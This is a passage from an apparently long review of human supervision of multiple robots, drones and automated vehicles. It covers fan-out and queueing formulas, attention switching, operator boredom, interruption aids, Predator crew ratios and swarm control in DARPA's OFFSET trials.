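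In another experiment, they measured the neglect and interaction times of 13 people, used these to predict how long various three-robot teams would take to find nine goals, and then had 24 other people run the teams. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes, teams made up mostly of robots with the more basic controls finished much sooner than predicted. Their operators had spread the robots out and waited for a goal to appear near one of them, which the model did not account for because it treated each robot's job as separate. The model still ranked the teams in nearly the right order, which is often sufficient for choosing between designs.

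### Time spent waiting for the operator

The original formula has every robot receiving attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a robot spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

Wait time is the time a robot spends in a queue while the operator is busy with another robot, plus the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The robot also waits while the operator works out what to do, but Cummings and Mitchell count that as part of interaction time.

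With nine minutes of neglect and one of interaction, an average wait of two minutes cuts the fan-out from 10 to 4. But the wait grows with the number of robots. The table shows the average wait in the queue if neglect and interaction times vary randomly, each following an exponential distribution, as queueing theory often assumes. These waits exclude the time an operator takes to notice a problem.

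| Robots | Average wait in the queue | Fan-out with that wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 seconds | 7.6 |
| 6 | 43 seconds | 6.2 |
| 7 | 58 seconds | 5.6 |
| 10 | 2 minutes | 4.0 |

A team of ten machines would produce a two-minute wait. If a manager measured that wait and cut the team to four, the wait would drop to 21 seconds, and the formula would then give a limit of seven. With seven machines, the wait would grow again and the limit would fall to five. Six is the largest team that stays within the formula's limit once the formula includes the wait that the team itself creates.

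Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones waited for their operator's attention in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences, using one of four versions of the planning software. A drone that needed help waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, but 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Including these waits lowered the estimated number of drones one person could handle, called the fan-out, by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

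The 36% reduction came with the most automated version of the software, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help. Only three people tested each version, so the ranking of the versions is tentative. Cummings and Mitchell also stress that even the corrected formula gives an upper limit and doesn't predict how many vehicles a person could actually control.

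Since unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, a good alarm might increase fan-out more than a better robot would. A robotaxi request desk removes much of this delay because the car sends a request for help, but only if its software detects the problem. Most of the remaining delay is queueing, which telephone companies and call centres have long modelled mathematically.

### A fleet as a queue

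*Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) suggests that remote workers could operate in teams that share a fleet. Pooling workers this way means sending each request to any free worker instead of giving each worker a fixed set of vehicles.

Take 100 vehicles that each ask for help once an hour, with an average of 60 seconds to handle each request. The offered load is 100 requests an hour multiplied by one-sixtieth of an hour, or 1.67, which is the number of workers kept busy on average. Two workers could just about keep up, but the waits would be long. To find out how long, call centres use the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote vehicle operators. With A for the offered load and N for the number of workers:

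X = (A^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

chance of having to wait = X ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + X)

average wait = chance of having to wait × handling time ÷ (N − A)

With three workers, X = 1.74 and a request has a 30% chance of having to wait. The average wait, including requests answered at once, is 0.30 × 60 ÷ 1.33, or about 13 seconds. By the same calculation, a fleet ten times as large with 20 workers has a shorter wait, even though each worker covers more vehicles.

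| | 100 vehicles, 3 workers | 1,000 vehicles, 20 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per worker | 33 | 50 |
| Share of time each worker is busy | 56% | 83% |
| Average wait with pooling | 13 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Average wait with fixed sets of vehicles | 75 seconds | 5 minutes |

With fixed sets, a car may wait for its own worker while another has nothing to do, but with pooling it waits only if everyone is busy. The chance of that is roughly a third for both fleets, but the wait is shorter at the larger desk. When everyone is busy, a worker there becomes free about every three seconds, compared with about every 20 seconds at the small desk, which has three workers.

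A worker assigned a fixed set of vehicles could cover only about 11 with an average wait of 13 seconds, so pooling three workers triples the number each can cover. Pooling helps this much only if every worker can help any vehicle. Robotaxis of one model in one city nearly meet that condition, but railway signallers usually don't, because they need to know the area.

The calculation assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that handling times are exponentially distributed, so most requests take less time than the average and a few take much longer. Finally, it assumes that nobody gives up waiting and that all the workers are equally fast. Requests from many vehicles at once break the assumption of independence, and *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models staffing for that case.

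The larger desk also has less slack. If requests rise by 20%, the average wait at the small desk doubles to 27 seconds. At the large desk, the offered load reaches 20, the same as the number of workers, so the queue keeps growing for as long as the rise lasts. A company that uses all the savings from pooling to cut staff will have very short waits on a normal day, but its queue will keep growing on a slightly busier one.

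The workers at the large desk are busy 83% of the time, which is also over the 70% limit from the research on drone operators. To get below that limit, the company would need 24 workers, each handling about 42 vehicles. The average wait would then be half a second. In a fleet of this size, the workload people can sustain limits the number of vehicles per worker before the average wait does.

To estimate the staff needed for all driving in the United States, Goodall assumes that each request takes five minutes and that one arises every 397 hours of driving, the rate at which Waymo's test cars in California switched out of self-driving mode in 2018. On these assumptions, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support the roughly 12 million vehicles on the road at any moment, or around 630 vehicles per operator employed. On average, only about 2,500 requests would be in progress at once, so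 most of the operators would presumably cover other shifts and busy hours. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, calculate that one remote driver could replace 14,840 human drivers if a tenth of vehicles were driverless. The two figures may count drivers differently, but a gap this wide suggests that such ratios depend mostly on the assumptions.

Pooling helps much less when each request takes a long time. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) describes a simulated fleet of trucks that rely on remote drivers. With a shared pool of three operators for every ten trucks, a truck waited in the queue for an average of 85 minutes because there were far too few operators for the amount of driving.

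### Leaving people some time to spare

Under both fan-out and the queueing formula, any free time an operator has beyond what is needed to keep waits short is wasted. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010), Whetten, Goodrich and Guo questioned this with an experiment in which 48 people searched a simulated area for bombs. Sixteen worked alone and the others in pairs. Some had six bomb-sniffing robots, and others had those plus eight mine-sweepers.

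People working in pairs each kept over 35% fewer robots active than people working alone. With both kinds of robot, they also reported less time pressure and answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander. Whetten and colleagues conclude that a lower fan-out doesn't always mean lower performance, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the bombs-only test, each member of a pair found 3.56 bombs on average, compared with 5 for someone working alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a real one. In the test with mines, a pair found about 30 and a lone operator 28. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small gain to the task, since the remaining mines were harder to find.

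Their stronger argument for spare capacity comes from a computer simulation with no human participants. In the original theory, an operator returns to a robot only when its performance has fallen to the lowest acceptable level. An operator with time to spare can return sooner, so the robot spends more of its time working well. In the simulation, total performance peaked when the operator had half as many robots as the formula allowed. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one with ten, even after a 20% loss for time spent communicating.

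The 50% figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, as Whetten and colleagues acknowledge. In particular, it assumes that each early visit improves the robot's performance. This is plausible for a search robot that drifts off course, but a robotaxi that is driving normally gains nothing from a remote worker's call. Two operators also cost twice as much as one, so whether the extra performance is worth it depends on wages and the value of the work. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2007), by Cummings, Nehme and others, had already accounted for performance as well as waiting, to find the best number of vehicles instead of the largest.

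### How far people trust the robot

Olsen and Wood had noticed that people interrupted robots that could have continued alone. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) built this into the formula by splitting neglect time into how long the robot can manage by itself and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the two times grows.

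The first example shows why a gap in either direction is a problem. The robot can work alone for nine minutes, but a nervous operator returns after four. That leaves time for only four other robots, so the fan-out is five. An overconfident operator returns after 14 minutes and visits 15 robots in each round. But each robot is idle for five of every 15 minutes, so on average only ten are working, the same number as with correct timing.

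As Perkins and colleagues had expected, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out in their experiment. The new model was more accurate, and *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a different test setting. Better robots may therefore not raise fan-out much until people learn how long they can leave the robots alone. Some signallers had the same difficulty with automatic route setting, which they kept checking because they couldn't predict what it would do.

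Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, extends the model to operators who give one command to a whole group. Group commands allow larger teams, but the operator sees less of each robot and has less control over it. Attention also remains a limit. In field trials cited in *GURU* (2026), one person supervised 100 robots, but the workload repeatedly rose above an overload threshold.

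### Planning with a fan-out number

Researchers still use fan-out, according to *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drones. The calculation takes little effort, since researchers can measure both times in a few hours with one robot.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots physical tasks, includes an estimate of this kind. In the most demanding of four tasks, which involved a test tube, a person spent 42 seconds helping one robot during 1,365 seconds of operation. At that rate, ten robots would keep one person busy about 31% of the time. Dividing the operating time by the helping time gives a fan-out of about 32, but with that many robots the person would be busy all the time and the robots would often have to queue. If the person is to be busy only 70% of the time, the number falls to about 22. According to the paper, such averages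 also don't limit how long robots wait or how many need help at once.

A planner can therefore use fan-out more safely to reject a plan than to approve one. If the fan-out is 10, a plan to give one person 20 machines will fail. A plan for eight might work, but the planner would also need to know how often requests coincide and whether the operator will notice them. Because fan-out is an average over time, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) turned it into a model of moment-to-moment workload in *Dynamic Operator Overload*.

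Fan-out can also show where to spend money. If each robot works alone for nine minutes, waits two minutes for help, and then gets help for one minute, halving the interaction time raises the fan-out from 4 to 4.6, while halving the wait raises it to 5.5. The original formula leaves out wait time, so a planner using it would choose the wrong improvement.

The formula doesn't specify how long a machine may wait for the operator, so the planner still has to decide. For the same neglect and interaction times, a planner could justify assigning one person many search robots in empty corridors but far fewer robotaxis that stop in traffic.

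## What it costs to switch attention between machines

The fan-out formula treats each visit to a machine as one block of interaction time. The operator spends some of that time on useful work, such as drawing a new route, and the rest on switching attention between machines. Suppose an operator is replanning drone A's route when drone B reports a problem. The operator has to notice the report, put the half-finished route aside, find out where B is and what has gone wrong, decide what to do, and send a command. The operator then returns to A, which has flown on, and tries to remember the plan for it.

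Crandall and colleagues use the term "switching interval" for the time an operator needs to catch up with a robot's state. The robot's performance can keep falling throughout this interval because the operator has not yet helped it. To keep performance above a given minimum, the operator therefore has to turn to the robot before it reaches that minimum.

### The steps of one switch

Operators tend to be slower to notice problems in machines that need less attention. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) had 16 people guide a simulated robot through a maze while doing sums on the same screen. People either steered the robot directly or set waypoints, which it followed by itself until it arrived or got stuck. Without an alarm, they took significantly longer to deal with a stopped robot if it had been following waypoints, because they had been free to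 become absorbed in the sums. An alarm with a beep and a flashing icon removed the difference.

An alarm covers only the problems that the software recognises. The operator has to spot the rest on the screen, and people are bad at this. Movement draws the eye, but if a drone turns while the operator is looking elsewhere, the display afterwards shows only its new course, not that it turned. Psychologists call the failure to notice such changes "change blindness", and Vallières et al. (2016) describe it as the source of many human errors.

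Once the operator has noticed drone B, they have to set aside the plan for drone A. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that unfinished goals fade like other memories, whereas older theories assumed that they stayed intact, stacked in order until the person returned to them. A person acts on whichever goal is most active in memory. Old goals linger, so a new goal needs time to become more active than they are. To resume a suspended goal, the person needs a cue that they linked to it before leaving and that is still there when they return. Altmann and Trafton tested the theory by simulating the times and errors of people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player often has to put one goal aside to deal with another.

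Experiments on interruptions largely support this account. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found that people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions, in tests of up to a minute. Hodgetts and Jones, in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, found the same pattern with a similar puzzle. In further experiments, they found that people resumed faster when they had a moment to prepare before the interruption, and had more difficulty resuming when the visual cues were altered during it.

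A supervisor who returns to a moving machine nearly always finds that the cues have changed. Unlike a puzzle, which stays as the player left it, drone A has moved and may have a new problem. The Lincoln signaller who made arrangements at one level crossing and forgot the other also seems to fit the theory. The signaller had to remember the second crossing while dealing with the first, and apparently nothing served as a reminder when it was time to let the train past.

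The supervisor also has to find out what has changed. In one of two experiments in *Situation awareness recovery*, people guided vehicles to targets and sometimes had to stop to search for something in another panel. After the interruption, they looked at more objects, for a shorter time each, and were more likely to return to objects they had already seen. The paper's explanation is that the extra scanning makes up for faded memories, and that familiar objects act as cues to earlier plans.

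Interruptions can come from the job itself, because helping one machine interrupts a supervisor's watch over all the others. In *Situation awareness reacquisition in a supervisory control task*, Gartenberg, McCurry and Trafton had people steer several drones around hazards. Some also had to operate a drone's payload when the drone reached its target, and their eye movements showed when they were catching up with the situation again.

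People also take longer to decide and act when they change to a different kind of action. They have to replace their task set, which is the group of goals and rules they keep ready for one kind of action. In a simulated game of capture the flag, people supervising teams of four or eight robots were faster when they repeated an action than when they changed to a different one, even though they chose when to change. Changing took longer with more highly automated robots, but no longer with eight robots than with four. If that holds elsewhere, a larger team adds to switching time mainly because it requires more switches, and a supervisor could save time by doing similar jobs one after another.

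People also reorganise their work when they have to switch too often. In the three-robot maze tests, some operators waited for goals to appear near a robot. Goodrich and colleagues attribute this to the robots being unable to run unattended for long enough for the operator to attend to each in turn.

### Two and a half minutes for each intervention

*Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) cites an average of 161 seconds per intervention in remote driving, a measurement from *Evaluation of Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2003). Mutzenich and colleagues give almost the same figure, 162 seconds, for operators to understand a vehicle that could not explain its problem. Both figures may come from the same trials, but the first covers a whole intervention and the second only the time to understand the situation, so it would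 be wrong to add them together.

*Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2004) compared interventions in arid and wooded terrain for early semi-autonomous vehicles driving cross-country. *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* (Scholtz, 2004) concluded that one operator could control two such vehicles in either terrain. Given the vehicles' age and the off-road setting, these results are a weak guide to how long a robotaxi request takes today.

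Nickerson and Skiena use the 161 seconds to show how delays build up. If four cars need help at about the same time, the last one waits through three interventions, or just over eight minutes, with nobody watching it.

If the difficult places are known in advance, a planner can space the vehicles so that only one needs help at a time. Nickerson and Skiena imagine cars that drive themselves except at roundabouts, where an operator has to take over. They simulated trips in which such places made up 30% of the route. Dividing the whole route by the difficult part suggests that one person could handle 3.3 cars, but the difficult stretches did not fit together perfectly. The simulated gain over sending cars one at a time was 2.8-fold when the cars took different routes and 2.3-fold when they all took the same one. Ordinary traffic would also disturb the spacing, unless a car could pull over and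 wait for the operator.

Another proposed solution is for a supervisor to watch many vehicles and pass each problem to a separate operator. The supervisor then avoids long interventions, but the operator who takes over has to work out what is going on from the beginning.

### When too little happens

A supervisor whose machines seldom need help rarely has to switch between them, but may stop paying attention. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), people spent four hours at a simulated control station. The software scheduled the vehicles, sometimes imperfectly, and needed human input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Asleep at the Wheel*, each person monitored four drones, and even some of the best performers read a book, fetched a snack or checked their phone.

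On average, people were distracted almost half the time. The top performer paid attention for most of the session, but the runner-up, who was distracted for almost a third of it, scored only 1% lower. He checked the vehicles periodically and gave them just enough attention to help when necessary. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. Regular checks may be a more realistic aim than four hours of unbroken attention, if problems can wait until the next check.

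Researchers disagree about why attention declines, and Wohleber et al. (2019) describe two explanations. Hancock blames the displays used in laboratory tests, which bore people and leave them feeling that they have no control. Real control rooms may not have this problem, and if they do, a better display might be enough to fix it. Warm and colleagues argue that automation itself makes lapses more likely, however good the display, because people monitor the machines instead of controlling them. If they are right, the supervisor needs more to do.

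People with too little to do may also make work for themselves. In low-workload experiments at MIT, operators of unmanned vehicles kept busy for much longer than the task required, and their share of busy time stayed similar however little it required.

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports a similar result from 24 people who monitored simulated automated vehicles in Coventry, England. Each person monitored fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles, for 15 minutes each. They watched videos from the cars and decided which ones needed help, but left the help to an imaginary remote operator. Situation awareness was best with five vehicles, and monitoring was best with five to seven. People could also monitor nine for a short time without a significant drop in performance. With only three, they tended to micromanage, calling for help when the car could have managed alone.

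*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) reports that, in the same experiment, each vehicle got into a situation that might need help about once every ten minutes. The supervisor therefore faced one every 200 seconds with three vehicles and one every 67 seconds with nine. Fifteen minutes is too short to produce the boredom of a four-hour shift, so supervising three vehicles might be even worse over a whole shift. But someone who also had to help the cars would probably reach their limit well below nine vehicles.

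Supervising more vehicles can therefore keep a supervisor alert but make it harder to catch up with each one, because the supervisor has usually been away from it for longer and more has changed. Suppose each vehicle needs help every 20 minutes on average, and the supervisor takes two minutes to deal with each request. The last column shows what happens if the extra catching up adds 30 seconds to each request.

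| Vehicles | Average time between requests | Time busy at 2 minutes per request | Time busy at 2.5 minutes per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 minutes | 30% | 38% |
| 5 | 4 minutes | 50% | 63% |
| 7 | 2.9 minutes | 70% | 88% |
| 9 | 2.2 minutes | 90% | 113% |

With three vehicles, the extra half-minute hardly matters, and the supervisor may even benefit from having more to do. With nine, it adds up to more work than one person can do, so vehicles stay stopped longer. The best number lies in between and depends on how often the vehicles need help and how long the supervisor takes to catch up, so the Coventry result of five to seven is not a general rule.

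### Which aids help people catch up

In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes compared several aids in a simulation of naval air defence. Thirty-five people watched a map showing about 50 aircraft and reported significant changes, such as an unidentified aircraft turning towards their ship. During each 15-minute run the screen went blank five times, for either 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

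One group had only the map and data about each aircraft. Another could also replay, at 20 times normal speed, events since the start of the last interruption. A third had a list called CHEX, which added a row for each significant change, and selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map. The table shows how long these groups took to report a change, excluding the time the screen was blank.

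| Aid | Change while the person was watching | Change during an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Map and data only | 17 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Replay | 22 seconds | 32 seconds |
| List of changes | 1 second | 10 seconds |

People with the list missed no changes. Replay was worse than no aid, because it took time to watch and people still overlooked changes in it. Yet they used it more than 30 times in each run, and did not use it less by the end of the experiment. A designer who relied on users' stated preferences or usage counts might well have kept the replay.

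Another group saw red triangles beside the aircraft that had changed. They missed few changes but made the most errors, because the triangles didn't show what had changed and they had to guess. An alert that only identifies which machine has a problem may leave the supervisor most of the work of finding out what is wrong.

The list had a big advantage in this test because it contained exactly the changes people had to report. Outside a simulation, software would miss some important events and list others that did not matter. Each group also had only about seven people, though the differences were large.

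Scott, Mercier and colleagues thought a better replay might still be useful. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, they had nine students supervise four simulated drones for 35 minutes and called each student into another room six times, for about two minutes each time. Some had a timeline that marked each event, and could click on a mark to see the map as it was at that moment. Others could also play back a period at ten times normal speed. The rest had neither aid, although everyone had a written message history.

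Students with either aid later noticed 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for students with neither. The aids seemed most useful when the current map lacked the information needed for a good decision. In one case, a danger zone had appeared on a drone's route and was moving south, so the drone should go round the north side. The map showed where the zone was but not which way it was moving. In such cases, students with the timeline alone tended to recover fastest, because they could jump straight to the event.

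When only one response was sensible, the aids tended to slow people down, because people checked the timeline before acting. Several also found the timeline cluttered. They mainly used the marks for threats and targets, and the marks for routine changes in the drones got in the way. With nine students in three groups, these results are only suggestive, and the overall difference in recovery time was not significant.

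Software can also decide which machine the operator should help next, for example by putting the quickest jobs first to keep the average wait short. In two experiments with teams of robots, however, operators who had to follow a set order did worse than predicted, whether the order was quickest first or first come, first served. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues analysed data from experiments in which guidance towards a better order had failed to help. They had earlier suggested that people may switch less well when they cannot choose the next task themselves. A ranked list that leaves the choice to the operator might avoid this, at least where no request is urgent.

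Bogg and Birrell tested a simpler alert in the Coventry experiment. The border around a car's video normally turned amber after the car had been stationary for ten seconds. When the researchers sometimes left this alert out, people intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help. The researchers had expected them to miss cars that needed it. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the amber border had reassured people that the car was aware of its situation. But they always removed the alert from a car's last event in a run, so the timing may also have affected the result.

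Text messages from the cars had a stronger effect. People called an operator 92% of the time when a car asked for help and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't. Relying on the messages works well if they are accurate, but it gives little protection when a car fails to detect its own problem. People were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, when the supervisor couldn't see how far they had got. Participants suggested a camera inside the car or more updates, but Coventry University reports that too many messages became distracting.

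An operator who takes over such a car without having watched it has no earlier picture of the scene to recall, so a list of changes since the last visit is of little use. The operator first needs to know why the car has stopped. This may be why operators in the field trials cited by Mutzenich and colleagues took so much longer when the vehicle could not report a cause, although the unexplained problems may also have been harder. Workers at a request desk face an unfamiliar scene with every request, but they can usually finish one before starting the next, so they have no half-finished task to remember.

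A machine that keeps working during an interruption also leaves the operator less to fix afterwards. Goodrich and colleagues had 11 people use three robots to catch three opponents, and interrupted the people at random with Tetris. The robots kept contact with opponents best when they could start searching without a command, follow an opponent they met and free themselves when stuck. But these abilities did not always make the team more successful, because two robots had to reach an opponent together to catch it.

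## Drones: from a crew for each aircraft to one pilot for many

The MQ-1 Predator and the larger MQ-9 Reaper are American military drones that can circle over an area for many hours, film it and fire missiles. Each aircraft normally has its own crew on the ground. Clausen's *Flying the RPA mission* lists three people in the control station: a pilot, a sensor operator who runs the cameras, and a mission intelligence coordinator. A fighter jet has a crew of one or two, so moving the crew to the ground did not reduce the number of people needed to operate each aircraft.

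A drone that has to watch the same place day and night needs several such crews. A week has 168 hours, so if everyone works 40 and nobody is ill, in training or on leave, each seat needs 4.2 people and the three seats need about 13. Absences would raise that number, which also excludes the mechanics and the analysts who study the video.

It also leaves out the separate pilots who handle take-off and landing. *A Division of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a squadron in Southwest Asia that flew Predators within 25 miles of its base, while crews in Nevada flew the rest of each mission. The squadron's commander said a six-second satellite delay was the only reason the Nevada pilots did not fly the whole mission. That delay is tolerable when a drone is circling at height, but not when a pilot has to correct for a gust just above the runway. The squadron had fewer than a dozen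 people, since one team can launch and land many aircraft in turn.

### Four Predators and one pilot

The US military wanted fewer pilots per aircraft from early on. In a test in the California desert, one pilot flew three small drones at once, though only through basic manoeuvres, according to *One Man, Many Robots* (2003). The Air Force then tried to have one pilot control four Predators. Its Multi-Aircraft Control system let the pilot attack a target with one while the other three circled.

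Testers flew two Predators this way for two days in September 2005, and four for the next two. Lieutenant Colonel Steven Tanner, quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*, said the pilots were impressed with the system and the situation awareness it gave them. Another officer called it a "quantum leap", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now, the Predator Four-Ship*. This praise came from people involved in a four-day test, so it is weak evidence of how pilots would find the system after months of long shifts. Dumboski (2006) reported in *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* that the system became operational in March 2006 and flew its first mission over Iraq.

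The system also saved less labour than a ratio of four to one suggests, because each Predator kept its own sensor operator. Four separate crews have four pilots and four sensor operators. Using one pilot for all four aircraft reduces the total from eight people to five. If each aircraft also keeps an intelligence coordinator, the total falls only from twelve to nine.

Three years later, one crew per aircraft was still normal. General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force's chief of staff, called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating" in May 2009, according to SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants” Is U.S.A.F* (2009). The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* set a long-term goal of a leaner force with more automated aircraft. But a director at General Atomics, which makes the drones, later told the defence publication Janes that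 the company's earlier multi-aircraft system "was not adopted". If that was the Predator system, the director presumably meant that it never became standard, since at least one squadron had used it.

The most likely reason is that the plan worked only when no more than one of the four aircraft needed the pilot's full attention. A pilot guiding a missile cannot stop to deal with another aircraft. If each aircraft needs full attention 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 5% of the time, or roughly an hour in a 20-hour patrol. If each needs it 20% of the time, the overlap rises to 18%. Overlaps would be more common still among drones supporting the same ground operation, because they would tend to get busy together.

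General Atomics' later system, Multi-Mission Control, avoids the problem by limiting what the pilot does. One pilot controls several MQ-9s, but only in transit and on routine surveillance. If one gets a strike mission, the pilot hands it over to a crew at a dedicated control station, according to UAS Vision.

An air force that assigns several aircraft to each pilot also needs pilots in reserve for strikes. If three pilots each watch four aircraft and the air force wants to be able to carry out two strikes at once, it needs two more pilots in reserve. That makes five pilots for twelve aircraft, or 2.4 aircraft per pilot instead of four.

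### Giving a group a goal

A pilot with four Predators still commands each one separately, so every added aircraft adds work. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, sort tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. They use a notation from computer science that describes how a program's running time grows with the size of the problem.

In the table, the operator draws one search area for the whole group, sets a route for each drone, or coordinates every pair of drones by hand. Coordinating pairs is one example of work that grows faster than the number of robots.

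| Task | Sycara and Lewis's notation | Actions for 4 drones | Actions for 40 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one search area | O(1) | 1 | 1 |
| Set a route for each drone | O(n) | 4 | 40 |
| Coordinate every pair | O(>n) | 6 | 780 |

When each drone has its own route, as the fan-out formula assumes, a second operator can take half of the drones. Sycara and Lewis cite experiments in which, even in this case, performance per robot declined smoothly as the team grew instead of collapsing at the fan-out number.

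An operator who coordinates robots by hand is overwhelmed much sooner, because helping one robot can create work with another. Sycara and Lewis give the example of two robots pushing a box. When one pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator has to make the other push too, and then the first needs attention again.

Group commands avoid this if the robots can coordinate among themselves. In a swarm, each robot follows simple rules about its neighbours, such as keeping a certain distance and heading the same way, and these rules produce the movement of the whole group. The operator's effort can stay the same however many robots join. But the designers have fixed most of the swarm's behaviour in advance, so the operator can't easily make it do something they did not foresee.

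In one experiment, 32 people guided a simulated swarm of robots that was gathering information at random locations. They could select robots and change what they were doing, or place beacons that influenced any robot nearby. In open terrain, both methods did worse than a program written for the task that ran without human help. In terrain with many obstacles and walls, where the program's rules were less suitable, people who selected robots did better than the program.

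### When it helps to leave a swarm alone

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues showed in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012) that a swarm, unlike the robots in early fan-out models, may need time to settle after a command. They call this "neglect benevolence".

A simulated swarm of 40 robots searched for coloured targets, and a target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it together. The operator gave the whole swarm a direction, but each robot misjudged it by a random amount. The robots then corrected themselves by repeatedly averaging their own direction with their neighbours'. Each new command brought back the errors, so the robots could not agree on a direction if the operator kept changing it.

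Twenty-one people each did the task three times, once with no delay, once with a ten-second delay in both directions, and once with the same delay plus a display of the robots' predicted positions. Connectivity in the table is a mathematical measure of how well the swarm holds together.

| Condition | Commands given | Connectivity | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
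| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

With the delay, people waited to see what a command had done before giving another, which kept the swarm together better. But they also found fewer targets, because they were steering by a picture that was ten seconds old and their commands took another ten seconds to arrive. With the prediction, they recovered most of this loss. The experiment does not show that waiting would help people find more targets when there is no delay, because the researchers did not vary the waiting time separately from the delay.

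A swarm can also change size during a mission as batteries run down and robots fail. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, had 34 people watch seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones, report the colour of the one that disappeared, and rate their workload. After a small decrease in swarm size, people tended to rate their workload the same as or higher than when the swarm had been that size all along. After a small increase, they tended to rate it the same or lower. When the size changed by eight or more drones, these differences faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

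A supervisor who has just lost a few drones may therefore not be ready for extra work immediately. The test covered only spotting a missing drone, which software could usually do. Hunt and colleagues also note that no single swarm size suits every task.

### The OFFSET trials

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested group commands with real vehicles in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. In six field trials from 2017 to 2021, small drones and wheeled robots explored mock towns. Programme manager Timothy Chung did not want 100 to 250 soldiers "running around with joysticks in their hands", according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*. Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, brought more than 300 vehicles to the last trial, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*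 (2021).

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the measured workload of the Raytheon team's two swarm commanders over 12 shifts at that trial. Each normally worked alone, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model they could turn and enlarge. The vehicles had to find printed tags that stood for hostile fighters, bombs and other objects. Some of the tags could disable a vehicle by radio.

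Before a mission, the team prepared a plan with several phases, and the commander, rather than steering the vehicles, started each phase when the time seemed right. Between phases the commander could order a "tactic", such as inspecting the outside of a building. Software then chose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. Drones flew home by themselves when they had finished or had a low battery, and vehicles that blocked one another first tried to get free without help. Adams compared the commander to an American football quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it, according to engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024).

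To estimate workload, the researchers recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. A model turned these into a score every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (about 3%) were in overload. These added up to about half an hour out of 17 hours and were unevenly spread.

| Period | Scores | Share in overload |
|---|---|---|
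| All 12 shifts | 12,181 | 3% |
| 16 November, while visitors watched | 432 | 16% |
| 16 November, after most had left | 1,216 | 5% |
| 17 November, with network faults | 1,250 | 6% |
| 18 November, two commanders, one measured | 1,046 | 0% |

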